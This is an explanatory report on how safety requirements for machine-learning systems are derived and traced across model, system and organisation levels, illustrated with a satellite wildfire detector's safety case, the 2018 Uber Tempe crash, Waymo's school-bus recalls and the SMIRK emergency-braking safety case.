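# How AI safety requirements depend on each other, and how they are traced across model, system and organisation

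## Model, system and organisation requirements, and what it means to trace them

A safety requirement states what a model, a system or an organisation must do, or what limits it must stay within, so that a hazard stays acceptably unlikely or mild. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as a fire that nobody has reported. Engineers have long written safety requirements for aircraft, railways and power stations, usually in layers. They derive narrower requirements for the parts from a requirement on the whole product, and record where each narrower requirement came from.

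Machine learning makes the layers harder to connect. Developers choose example data, train the model on it and measure how often its output is right, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. That measurement describes the model, but the hazard arises in the product around it. Whether the hazard leads to harm often also depends on the people who answer the alarm, install the update or decide whether the product may stay in use.

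Requirements therefore fall at three levels. Model-level requirements cover the trained model and its data. For example, one might set a minimum recall for pedestrians within 50 metres, which is the share of those pedestrians that the model must detect. System-level requirements cover the whole product in use, including its sensors, other software, monitors and human users. Organisation-level requirements cover the people and processes that build, approve, run and change the system. A company might forbid staff to install a retrained model before an independent team has tested it.

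The case for treating the organisation as a separate level comes largely from past disasters. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and other failures. They count review and approval, purchasing and staff incentives as parts of an AI system. They argue that accidents can happen when no component has failed, and that good benchmark scores are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. Much of their evidence predates modern AI, but their point about accidents without component failure applies to any product that contains a model.

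Researchers have paid less attention to the connections between levels. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) surveys methods for writing requirements for machine-learning components and finds little work that derives them systematically and keeps them traceable to the system's requirements.

### A satellite service that reports wildfires

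One of the more complete public examples is a wildfire-alert service from ACTIONS, a space demonstration project. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* is about this project. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety case for the service's fire detector, following AMLAS, a method for arguing the safety of machine-learning components. A safety case argues step by step, with evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting are acceptably low. "Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers similar arguments about other properties.

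The design has eight small satellites circling the Earth at 450 kilometres, each with a camera that records several bands of visible and infrared light. A neural network on board marks the pixels that appear to show fire. The satellite then sends the ground a text alert of about 5 kilobytes, instead of a full image of about 20 megabytes, and the alert goes on to a response authority such as the fire service. The planned region was Oregon. The detector had not gone into orbit when Hawkins and colleagues published, so their evidence comes from stored satellite images and a simulation that included hardware.

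A safety assessment of the whole service found that it could miss an emergency or send responders to a false one. These two hazards led to four system requirements.

| Requirement on the service | Share given to the machine-learning component | Resulting model requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Locate an active wildfire within 200 metres of its true position | Part | Every point the model marks lies less than 6 pixels outside the real fire |
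| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None | None |
| Identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite instrument captures in the area | Part | Detect the presence of a fire in an image frame for 95% of real fires above an accepted threshold |
| Raise false alarms no more often than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month | Part | Report a fire where there is none at most 52 times a month |

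Allocation means assigning a system requirement, or a share of it, to a particular component or organisation. Here the timing requirement stayed with the system, because how soon the fire service hears of a fire depends mainly on how long communication takes and how often a satellite passes overhead. The number of satellites determines how often one passes, and a better neural network would not change that.

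The word "part" appears in the other three rows because the camera, the satellite's pointing, the radio link and the ground station also affect whether a fire appears in the right place on somebody's screen. None of the four requirements concerns machine learning, and Hawkins and colleagues note that they would apply equally to a conventional program doing the same job.

### From 95% of fires to a score on image tiles

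Refinement means rewriting a requirement as more specific ones at a lower level, which together are meant to ensure the original is met. The third requirement in the table shows how much refinement can change a requirement.

The 95% figure comes from NASA's existing service, the Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS), which misses about 5% of fires. Hawkins and colleagues decided that the new service had to match it. At the system level, the 95% applies only to active wildfires that the instrument captures, so a fire that starts and burns out between two passes does not count against the service.

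At the model level, the 95% applies to fires that meet the Schroeder conditions, a widely accepted threshold for labelling active fire in satellite data. Under a further model requirement, the performance figures must also hold in forest, farmland, towns, industrial areas and grassland, with different amounts of cloud and in every season. Night, desert and sea are out of scope, as are fires that are smaller than 30 by 30 metres or below the threshold.

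The next step down is ten requirements for the data, including which land types the images must show, how closely they must resemble the satellite's own images, and how accurate the labels must be. One requires a label to extend no more than six pixels outside the edge of the real fire, which applies the model's location limit to the training examples.

The developers then tested the model by cutting images into tiles of 48 by 48 pixels and comparing the area that the model marked as fire with the labelled area. They divided the overlap by the total area that the two covered together, and counted a miss when the result was below 0.3. The model missed 8 times on 1,000 tiles. Hawkins and colleagues report this as finding 99.2% of visible fires, well above the requirement.

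Each step is reasonable, but the unit counted changes from wildfires to fires in a frame and then to tiles. The 99.2% is a share of tiles, so if some of the 1,000 tiles contained no fire, the share of fires found was lower. The scope has also narrowed, because no model requirement covers small fires or fires burning at night, which are still active wildfires.

### Laying out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation

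Hawkins and colleagues present their safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing an argument as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) sets out the rules. The diagram starts with a claim at the top and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

| Element | Shape | Example from the wildfire safety case |
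|---|---|---|
| Goal: a claim | Rectangle | The model satisfies its safety requirements |
| Strategy: how a goal breaks down | Parallelogram | Treat performance and robustness separately |
| Context: the setting in which a claim holds | Rounded rectangle | The description of the service and its operating environment |
| Assumption: a claim taken as true | Oval marked A | The system safety process identified the system requirements correctly |
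| Justification: a reason for a step | Oval marked J | Why the internal test results show that the requirements hold |
| Solution: evidence | Circle | The verification test results |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run from the claim to its context, assumptions and justifications. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the argument is valid only where its stated context and assumptions hold. For example, a claim about a detector for Oregon in daylight does not apply to Australia at night.

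The part of the wildfire diagram that joins the model to the system has two separate goals, which are that the model requirements are correctly defined and that the model satisfies them. Separating them is useful because a model can pass every test of a badly chosen requirement. Several rounds of testing support the claim that the model meets its requirements, but the claim that they are the right requirements is supported only by a written rationale of about a paragraph for each requirement.

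Readers need to take particular care with assumptions, because nobody argues for them at that point in the diagram. In a document that maps GSN onto a more general format for assurance cases, the SCSC treats an assumption as an ordinary claim with its status set to "assumed". The wildfire case, for example, assumes that the four system requirements are the right ones and leaves the proof to a safety case for the whole service, which was outside the study.

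### When the lower requirements secure the higher one

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how software relates to the world around it, described what a sound step between levels needs in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They distinguished three kinds of statement, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* restates their definitions for students. A requirement, R, describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A domain assumption, W, describes the world as it is with or without the machine. A specification, S, describes something that engineers can build directly. The specification is adequate when

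W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so if everything on its left is true, what is on its right must be true too. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the condition as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

The running example in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, an automatic handbrake, shows why W is needed. The requirement is that the brake releases when the driver wants to set off, and only then. The specification is that the controller releases the brake when a sensor shows the motor speeding up. For the specification to satisfy the requirement, engineers must assume that the motor speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But on a hot day, the air conditioner speeds it up too. The controller then meets its specification but releases the brake when the driver doesn't want to set off.

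The same kind of mistake can happen in service. Van Lamsweerde suggests that it may have led to a serious incident when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. The braking logic may have depended on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane skims over standing water.

Van Lamsweerde calls the reasoning from specification and assumptions to requirement a satisfaction argument, and adds that the statements on the left must be consistent with one another. Such arguments can form a chain, with the conclusion of one serving as a premise of the next. That makes it possible to extend the condition to three levels. The notation below is new here and does not come from Zave and Jackson:

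M, C, O, W ⊢ R

R, O, W ⊢ G

M stands for the model requirements, C for the requirements on the rest of the system, O for the requirements on organisations and W for the domain assumptions. R is now the system requirement, and G is the goal that the hazard stays acceptable.

For the wildfire service, M includes finding 95% of the fires in scope. C includes a camera that produces images like those in the training data and a radio link that delivers the alerts. O might include a rule that engineers load only the tested version of the model onto the satellites, and W the assumption that few wildfires fall outside the model's scope. Together these should give R, a service that identifies 95% of captured wildfires. The second line needs more from people: somebody at the fire service has to read the alert, believe it and send a crew. (The organisational examples are illustrations, since Hawkins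 and colleagues leave the fire service's response to the safety case for the whole service.)

Without C, O and W, nothing about R or G follows from M. The network would keep its 99.2% on stored images even if the camera drifted out of focus, the radio link failed or a tired operator had muted the alerts. The organisation also depends on the model, because operators who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore real alerts, or even switch the system off. Hawkins and colleagues limit false alarms partly for this reason.

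Assumptions about people differ from assumptions about nature because engineers can train an operator but cannot change how fire spreads. Van Lamsweerde uses "expectation" for an assumption about behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, and notes that it may call for a written procedure for people to follow. In this report's terms, an expectation often needs to become an organisation-level requirement, with somebody responsible for meeting it.

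Percentages complicate the picture. Van Lamsweerde warns that satisfaction arguments get much harder when a requirement has the form "in at least X% of cases", and that engineers have little support for such requirements. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that a fire counts as identified only once its alert reaches the ground, that the model misses every fire outside its scope, and that the losses at each stage are independent. The service's detection rate is then a product:

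share of fires in scope × share of those that the model detects × share of alerts delivered

If the model detects exactly 95% of fires, as its requirement allows, the share of fires in scope and the share of alerts delivered must both be 100%, which leaves no allowance for error in the rest of the system. The model's measured 99.2% leaves a little room for error elsewhere. But with 98% of fires in scope and 97% of alerts delivered, the product is about 94.3%, so the service falls short of 95% although each figure is high. Hawkins and colleagues do not publish an error budget of this kind. Meeting their model requirement ensures that the system requirement is met only if the model does better than required or almost nothing goes wrong elsewhere.

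### Five ways requirements depend on each other

Refinement is the dependency that engineers record most readily, but there are at least four others. The wildfire service has an example of each.

- Refinement: the service's 200-metre limit on location becomes a six-pixel limit for the model.
- Reliance on an assumption: six pixels keep the error under 200 metres only while each pixel covers no more than about 33 metres of ground.
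- Conflict: extra satellites would bring alerts sooner, but they would also take more images and so, at the same error rate, raise more false alarms each month.
- Shared evidence or common cause: one set of labels both trained the model and scored its first test, so a labelling error could distort both.
- Feedback from operation: staff on the ground can compare alerts with other records of fires, and the differences may lead to a new version of the model.

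The conflict crosses levels because buying satellites would affect both the timing requirement, in which the machine-learning component has no part, and the accuracy that the model needs for each image. The limit of 52 false alarms is a monthly total, so the model would have to be more accurate on each image to stay within it as the number of images grew. A team that looked only at the model's own requirements would miss this change.

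Common causes are harder to notice. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that intense heat in towns may be wrongly labelled as fire in their main dataset. The first internal test used labels from the same dataset, and the model raised no false alarms. A team from another organisation then collected separate images for verification, and the model raised many false alarms on every urban image, all of which came from the Tokyo area. The labels are a plausible explanation, though Hawkins and colleagues do not say they were to blame. If a hot factory roof is labelled as fire, a model that learns to classify it as fire will score well against those labels. Two requirements, one on missed fires and one on false alarms, had relied on the first test.

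### Tracing forwards, backwards and after a change

A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and its source, its refinements or the evidence that it is met. Gotel and Finkelstein's much-cited 1994 paper, *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, defined traceability as the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement forwards and backwards.

Forward tracing follows the links from a requirement to whatever was derived from it. From the 95% requirement, it leads to the model requirement, the data requirements and the test results, and it exposes any requirement that nobody has tested. Backward tracing follows the links from a result to the reasons for it. An engineer who wonders why labels must be accurate to six pixels can trace that requirement back to the 200-metre limit, and from there to the hazard of a missed emergency.

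Gotel and Finkelstein also divided a requirement's life into the period before it enters the agreed specification and the period after. Their year-long study involved more than 100 practitioners, and most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier period. Practitioners could often follow a requirement into the design, but had much more trouble finding out where it had come from and why. Gotel and Finkelstein also noted that writing information down does not keep it up to date. The wildfire safety case gives a reason for every model requirement, but it does not include the assessment that produced its two hazards and four system requirements.

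Trace links are worth the effort mainly when something changes. Change impact analysis means following them from the changed item to every requirement, argument and piece of evidence that somebody must check again. The Tokyo result is a good test of this. Hawkins and colleagues concluded from it that the model is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should state this as a limitation of use.

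That one sentence affects several requirements. Towns were among the conditions the model had to handle, so the robustness requirement needs to change, as do the data requirements that refer to the same list of conditions. The higher-level requirement that the service identify 95% of captured wildfires in its area still applies, with no exception for towns. The system's designers could suppress alerts over built-up land, which would reduce false alarms but also hide real fires there. They could instead keep the alerts and ask the fire service to confirm them by other means, which creates a new organisation-level requirement. Either way, somebody has to reopen the argument about the hazards.

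The analysis can only follow links that exist, and links between requirements often leave out the assumptions. Suppose the operator replaced the camera with one in which each pixel covered 40 metres instead of 30. Six pixels would then span 240 metres, and the service could break its 200-metre limit while the model still met its requirement. Neither requirement's wording would have changed, so a search along the link between them would find nothing. Van Lamsweerde wants assumptions included in the traceable record so that when one stops being true, engineers can see which specifications depended on it.

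### Trace links and satisfaction arguments

A trace link records that two items are connected. A satisfaction argument gives the reasons why meeting the lower-level requirements, under stated assumptions, is enough to meet the higher-level one. Software can check that every requirement has a link, but someone with knowledge of the relevant domain has to judge whether the reasoning behind each link is sound.

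The false-alarm requirement has a complete set of links, but its argument is weak. The hazard of a false emergency leads to the rule that the service must raise no more false alarms than the current one, which leads to the model's limit of 52 a month and then to test results. But 52 is roughly the number of false alarms that FIRMS raises each month across the United States, out of about 5,000 detections. Hawkins and colleagues took the national figure as indicative for Oregon. If Oregon accounted for one in twenty of those false alarms, matching FIRMS there would mean two or three a month. A model could then meet its requirement and still send Oregon's firefighters out on false alarms many times more often than the current service does.

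The evidence at the bottom has a similar gap. The model made 921 detections in the simulated passes over Oregon. Hawkins and colleagues judged them by eye, because the FIRMS records came from a different time of day, and counted the false alarms in three ways. There were none by the most generous count, 27 by the middle one and 96 by the strictest. They compared these counts directly with the limit of 52 and described the strictest as a marginal miss. But the limit is for a month, and the counts are for a set of simulated passes. Comparing the two requires assuming how many such passes there are in a month, and the safety case does not state that assumption.

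A false assumption can also do harm when the model performs well by its own measure. Kroll and colleagues cite a healthcare model in the United States that helped decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. A trace link from "find the sickest patients" to "predict cost accurately" would have recorded the developers' choice correctly, and accurate cost predictions would have satisfied the lower requirement. But the link depended on the assumption that spending follows illness, which was false for these patients.

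## Two failures on the road: Uber in Tempe and Waymo at school buses

The wildfire detector had not reached orbit when its safety case was published, so nobody could check its assumptions against events. Driverless cars have been on public roads for years, and US agencies have published detailed accounts of cases where one level depended on something another level failed to provide. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, in some cases after the company had installed a fix.

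### What the software did in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the Tempe crash. It was published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 approached at about 45 mph, controlled by an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was still developing. An employee, whom ATG called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

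The system combined data from eight radars, 11 cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle already in one.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's history. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no set goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

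| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
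| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar had picked her up at about 107 metres, and the system tracked her until the crash. This would have counted as a success under a requirement to detect obstacles and as a miss under one on pedestrian recall. Neither requirement would have covered the stability of the classification, which the path prediction depended on. The NTSB does not give accuracy figures for the software, so it is unclear from its account whether the classification rarely switched like this or did so on every drive.

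### One second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after it first detected her. ATG defined an emergency as a situation needing braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second, which ATG called action suppression, because ATG worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

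If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The one-second wait was a smaller problem than the late recognition. Under ATG's limit of 5 m/s³ on how fast braking could increase, it would take 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. Braking immediately within ATG's limits would have reduced the impact speed but, by the system's calculation, could not have prevented the collision.

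The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

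The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed for the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either stopped in time or slowed substantially. The NTSB concluded that ATG had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

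### One operator and a rule about phones

That left the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. Her last downward look began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

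Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. ATG then installed a tablet that made the notes simpler to enter, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. But the second person had also been able to spot hazards and keep the driver to the rules, which the tablet could not do. The driver now had to look away from the road to enter notes.

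ATG banned phones, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, so managers knew the rule alone was not enough. A camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. ATG had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

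The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Complacency creates a dependency between levels, because improving the model can weaken the human check on it. An organisation that relies on that check therefore has to supervise operators more closely as the software improves. ATG had instead cut the number of people in the car from two to one.

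### The requirements and assumptions behind each gap

ATG's requirements documents are not part of the public account, so the wording below is a reconstruction from the NTSB's findings.

| Level | Requirement | Assumption it relied on | Evidence against the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Predict the path of anyone crossing the road | People cross at crosswalks, or the software keeps classifying them as pedestrians | Operators often met people crossing elsewhere |
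| System | Avoid any person in the car's path, or reduce the force of the impact | The operator acts in time without an alert | With 1.2 seconds left, stopping took about 2.1 seconds even at full braking |
| System | Brake at least as well as the Volvo system that is switched off | Other safeguards make up the difference | ATG's system braked less hard and did not brake to soften an impact |
| Organisation | Keep the operator watching the road | Training and a phone ban are enough | ATG had already caught 18 operators using phones |
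| Organisation | Check what depends on a safeguard before removing it | The second person was there only to take notes | That person could also watch for hazards |

The first row is the most striking because one part of ATG had already identified the hazard. ATG trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, but its software had no corresponding provision. Tracing backward from the training exercise to the hazard, and then forward to the software, would have shown this gap.

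Each level could look acceptable if the next one worked. ATG could tolerate perception mistakes because the operator was expected to catch them, and could put only one operator in the car because a rule required that person to pay attention. The NTSB said more generally that the danger of a test system's limitations depends on the safeguards around it.

### What the NTSB recommended and what Uber changed

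The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed ATG's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The state had not asked companies for an application or safety plan if they tested with a person in the car.

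Only one of its six recommendations was for Uber. ATG was to finish setting up a safety management system, meaning documented policies, roles and processes for finding and controlling risks. The 2026 UN rules for driverless vehicles make such a system a legal duty. Two other recommendations were for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads and to evaluate them. Two were for Arizona to require applications that included a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review them. The sixth was for the association of state motor-vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same.

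ATG resumed testing in December 2018 with changes at every level:

- The software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere.
- The one-second wait was gone, the car braked even if it could only soften an impact, and Volvo's automatic braking stayed on.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.
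- A new safety department, independent of the development team, began work on a safety management system that ATG expected to take four to five years.

ATG simulated the crash with its new software. The simulated car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking with more than four seconds left, and did not hit her. This is good evidence about one scenario, though it comes from the company's own simulation.

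ATG reported that false alarms had not increased after it removed the one-second wait, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result might not hold at the 45 mph allowed in Tempe. The NTSB concluded that the changes to oversight and safety management "begin to address" the deficiencies.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless robotaxis. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. This is an unusually clear system requirement because it sets no percentage threshold and applies whether or not a child is in sight.

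NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one incident. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped school bus near students getting off, and turned left around it past the extended stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

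Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to two pieces of software. An older feature kept the cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on.

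This was a conflict between requirements, one of the five kinds of dependency described earlier. The requirements to stay out of a bus's way and to stay stopped for a bus had not changed, but a change to a third piece of software, the prediction software, brought them into conflict. Change impact analysis would have found the problem only if the prediction software had been linked to every feature that used its output. Waymo does not state whether it did such an analysis, or whether its pre-release tests included stopped school buses.

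Waymo's monitoring after release worked fairly quickly. The first known case was on 22 September, and in October engineers noticed that cases were increasing and found the cause. A safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, after the repair was complete. It linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

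### Whether the fix secured the rule

Waymo describes the fix as stopping the software from putting the need to get out of a bus's way above the need to stay stopped, along with other unspecified improvements. It released the fix "following successful validation", but the recall report gives no number of tests, scenarios or pass mark. The link from the fault to the fix is clear. Getting from the fix to the traffic rule takes several further assumptions:

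- The software recognises the bus and its signals.
- No other feature makes the car drive past.
- Anyone whom the car asks for help gives the right answer.

Waymo also claimed only that its cars had improved, not that they now complied. In Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025), the company said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". The Austin school district asked Waymo to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer also cited a low rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians, but that is evidence for a different requirement.

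The assumption about human help failed on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the rollout ended. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

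The fix may have worked as Waymo designed it. The car stopped, then moved off after a remote agent answered its question wrongly, and there is no sign that it had calculated that it was in the bus's way. An organisation-level requirement was missing or failed, perhaps one that agents answer "no" only after seeing that the lights are off and the stop arms folded. The NTSB has not explained what the agent could see, how long they had to answer or what training Waymo had given. Less than six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

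The recall also covered less than the regulator, NHTSA, was investigating. Waymo defined the defect as cars setting off again too soon after stopping or starting to stop. NHTSA was investigating any pass while the stop arm was extended, as well as passes while a bus was preparing to load or unload, loading or unloading, or finishing. Waymo could fix the defect it had defined and its cars could still break the rule in other ways.

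On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause as of March 2026. Later in November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over manual traffic control, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026).

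The violations after the fix show that the cars still broke the traffic rule at times, but the fix may have reduced how often they did. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and there have been about nine months of school since. At a quarter of the old rate, nine months would still produce slightly more incidents than two months at the full rate. The public cannot compare the actual rates because NHTSA has not disclosed its total, as Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

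Waymo's main reply is that it has received no citations since March, but citations can miss violations because somebody has to record the violation and an authority has to act on it. The first case in Waymo's recall report, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove past, before and after the fix. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but the recall report, filed a week later, does not give that number.

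## SMIRK, a published safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

SMIRK, a Swedish demonstration of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, is open enough for outsiders to check from end to end. Uber's requirements documents, by contrast, are not public, and Waymo has not published the tests behind its school-bus fix. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out SMIRK's requirements, test results and safety case, and the researchers also released the code and 185 gigabytes of images. They followed every stage of AMLAS, the University of York method behind the wildfire safety case, and believe they were the first to do so without the method's inventors on the team.

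SMIRK runs only in a car simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They deliberately chose a narrow operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

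### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages that run alongside its development. At the end of each stage, developers write part of the safety argument by filling in a template in Goal Structuring Notation.

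| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | The allocated requirements | Requirements on the model's performance and robustness; evidence that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | The model requirements | Data requirements and reasons for them; three separate data sets; checks on the data |
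| 4. Learning | The model requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; internal test results; a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model requirements; the model; verification data that its developers have not seen | Independent test results; a log of how the testers got them |
| 6. Deployment | The model; the system requirements from stage 1; descriptions of the system and its environment; realistic scenarios | Test results for the whole system; a log of the errors to expect |

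Engineers use the system requirements in stages 1 and 6. In stage 1, they use them to decide what the component must do, without mentioning any machine-learning technique or measure. Stages 2 to 5 concern the model and its data. In stage 6, the engineers put the model into the system and test the result against the same requirements. A failure at any stage can send them back to an earlier one, for example to collect more images.

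AMLAS does not cover how the system's own safety process allocates requirements before stage 1. As in the wildfire case, the argument assumes that this process allocated the right ones. SMIRK has all 34 items (AMLAS calls them artefacts) involved in the six stages, including the templates and the finished arguments.

### How the car decides to brake

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object both keep their current speed and direction. If that time is less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a neural network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian.

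A "safety cage" then checks the detection. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the picture inside the box and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder has learned to rebuild the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike those images, and the cage rejects the detection. Simple rules also reject impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes, the car brakes with full force.

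Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images show, and leaves any braking to the driver.

### From one rule to the model's requirements

SMIRK has one system safety requirement: to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. All the project's partners took part in a workshop, where they identified two hazards. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated this as slightly less severe but much harder to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

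The developers split the rule the same way. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under four seconds. The "only if" became a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. This is narrower than the original "only if", because a roadside poster of a person might closely resemble the training data and so would not have to be rejected. A limit on false positives at the next level covers some of this gap, but the tests used only plain geometric shapes as non-pedestrians.

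Six performance requirements follow. All apply once the time to collision is under four seconds:

- Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
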